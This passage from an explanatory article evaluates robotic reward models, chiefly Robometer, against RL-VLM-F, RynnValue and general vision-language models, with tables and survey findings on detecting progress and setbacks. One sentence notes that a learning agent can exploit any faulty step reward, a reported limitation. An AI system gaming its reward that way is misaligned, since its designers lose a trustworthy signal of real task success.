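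A test in simulation offers better evidence for the step-by-step rewards. Agents could eventually master two tasks with a reward for success alone, but they learned two to four times as efficiently with a version of Robometer.

Robometer can also select recordings for a robot to imitate. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues cut 50 recordings of a two-armed robot into 615 pieces. For each instruction, they ranked the pieces either by how steadily the predicted progress rose or by how often each piece won when the model compared it with the others, and kept the top 100. On two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's selections succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on the best alternative selection.

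### Full videos against final frames

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also compared Robometer's preference predictions with those of RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method. In their test, RL-VLM-F used a general vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose between the final frames of two trajectories, while Robometer received eight frames from each. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in 500 comparisons per dataset.

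| Robot setup | RL-VLM-F, different quality | Robometer, different quality | RL-VLM-F, different tasks | Robometer, different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka (USC) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| Koch | 54.4 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| Trossen | 66.7 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 99.0 |
| xArm | 48.6 | 88.9 | 73.3 | 98.2 |
| Franka (MIT) | 54.4 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 98.4 |
| SO-101 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
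| *Average* | 55.5 | 82.5 | 65.1 | 97.6 |

Some of these tasks can't be judged from the last frame alone. It doesn't show whether the robot stirred a pot or, in another task, avoided an object while moving a computer mouse. But the two systems differ in much more than the number of frames. Robometer had trained on a million trajectories and on these kinds of comparison, while GPT-5-mini received only a written prompt. The prompt also allowed it to answer that there was no discernible difference, which could never match the correct order.

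The results suggest that training mattered a great deal. Robometer's lead was larger for comparisons between different tasks (32.5 percentage points) than for comparisons between attempts of different quality (27.0), even though the last frame should often show which task a robot has done. On a benchmark of attempts graded from 1 to 5, however, GPT-5-mini had a lower average error (0.69) than a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data (0.75).

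The 500 comparisons are also less evidence than they seem, because the smallest dataset has only 24 trajectories, which allow 276 different pairs. A cleaner test would be to train Robometer twice on the same comparisons, once with all eight frames and once with only the last.

### When progress doesn't grow with time

A survey from November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues), sorts 114 methods by the question their output answers. The 23 "relative" methods determine which behaviour is better. Some are pairwise comparators, which compare two items directly, while others learn from preferences to score each item separately, often with the Bradley–Terry formula. RL-VLM-F belongs to the second group because it trains a reward network on the choices of a general vision-language model. The Preference Transformer would fit there too, but the survey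 covers only methods that use large pretrained models.

Another 29 methods estimate absolute progress, 26 estimate quantities such as the time remaining, and 12 judge whether the robot has succeeded or will fail. The survey counts Robometer among 24 hybrids because it predicts progress, success and preference.

Many progress models learn from the times of frames in successful recordings, as Robometer does with its targets of $t/T$. If a robot takes eight seconds to put a cup on a shelf, the frame at four seconds gets a target of 0.5. Such targets assume that progress grows with time.

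- If it waits from the second to the sixth second, its progress target rises from 0.25 to 0.75 while nothing changes.
- If it drops the cup after four seconds and then picks it up again, the target one second after the drop is 0.625, higher than the 0.5 just before it.
- If it moves away from the shelf for a few seconds, the target rises whether the detour was necessary, for example to get a better grip, or a waste of time.

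Robometer has some protection against these errors because it doesn't apply rising targets to failed attempts and uses falling targets for rewound videos. In one example, its estimate rose as an arm carried a marker towards a pen holder, then decreased sharply when the marker fell. But a rewound video is an imperfect substitute for a real mistake because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, a real drop happens forwards in time.

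One study tested 27 reward models and general models on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for when each part of the task was achieved or lost. On successful attempts, Robometer's progress estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with elapsed time. This is a common measure, but estimates based only on elapsed time would score 1.00 without using the video, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands the task.

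Setbacks are harder for Robometer to recognise. Its estimate fell in only 26% of the one-second intervals where the robot lost progress, and rose in the rest. When the estimate fell, the robot had lost progress only 18% of the time. Robometer did better when a robot lost something it had already achieved, recognising 55% of these changes, but there were only 66 of them, from seven attempts.

Robometer's final scores were much more reliable. All of the attempts in its top-scoring tenth had fully completed the task, compared with 47% of a random selection. This is enough for choosing good recordings, but an agent that learns from step-by-step rewards can exploit any bad step that the model rewards. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is good enough yet to train such an agent.

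### Changing the frames

In the survey's tests, the general model Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked finished attempts with a $\tau$ of 0.601 when it received the frames in order, but only 0.271 when it received them shuffled. The instructions differed too, so the drop isn't purely an effect of order.

Seven general models judged progress both from pairs of neighbouring frames and from the whole video. When judging the whole video, all seven reported fewer false setbacks but missed more real ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of predicted setbacks that were real rose from 33% to 74%, while the share of real setbacks it caught fell from 36% to 24%. Part of this difference comes from the answer format, because the models could leave a score unchanged only when they judged the whole video.

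Giving a model more frames doesn't necessarily help it use the order of those frames. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge generated video, tested eleven models with four frames and then with as many as each could accept. The extra frames raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on videos with repeated frames, but by only 1.5 points on videos with shuffled frames.

Showing video frames in order may even harm training by giving a model a shortcut. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a model to predict the seconds left until a robot finishes, from timestamps, without preference data. If the frames are in order and evenly spaced, the correct answers form a regular countdown, which a model can continue while using little information about the robot from the images. It may then predict the same countdown for a failed attempt as for a successful one.

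Huang and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames during training and sampled them at irregular times. On the videos used to test Robometer, their model reached a $\tau$ of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best model trained on preferences. That comparison doesn't show how much the shuffling helped, because the two models also differed in their training data and targets.

RynnValue did not keep its lead in the survey's tests. Its four-billion-parameter version ranked finished attempts slightly worse than Robometer, with a $\tau$ of 0.419 against 0.473. It detected about twice as many setbacks (51% against 26%) but fewer real advances (68% against 87%).
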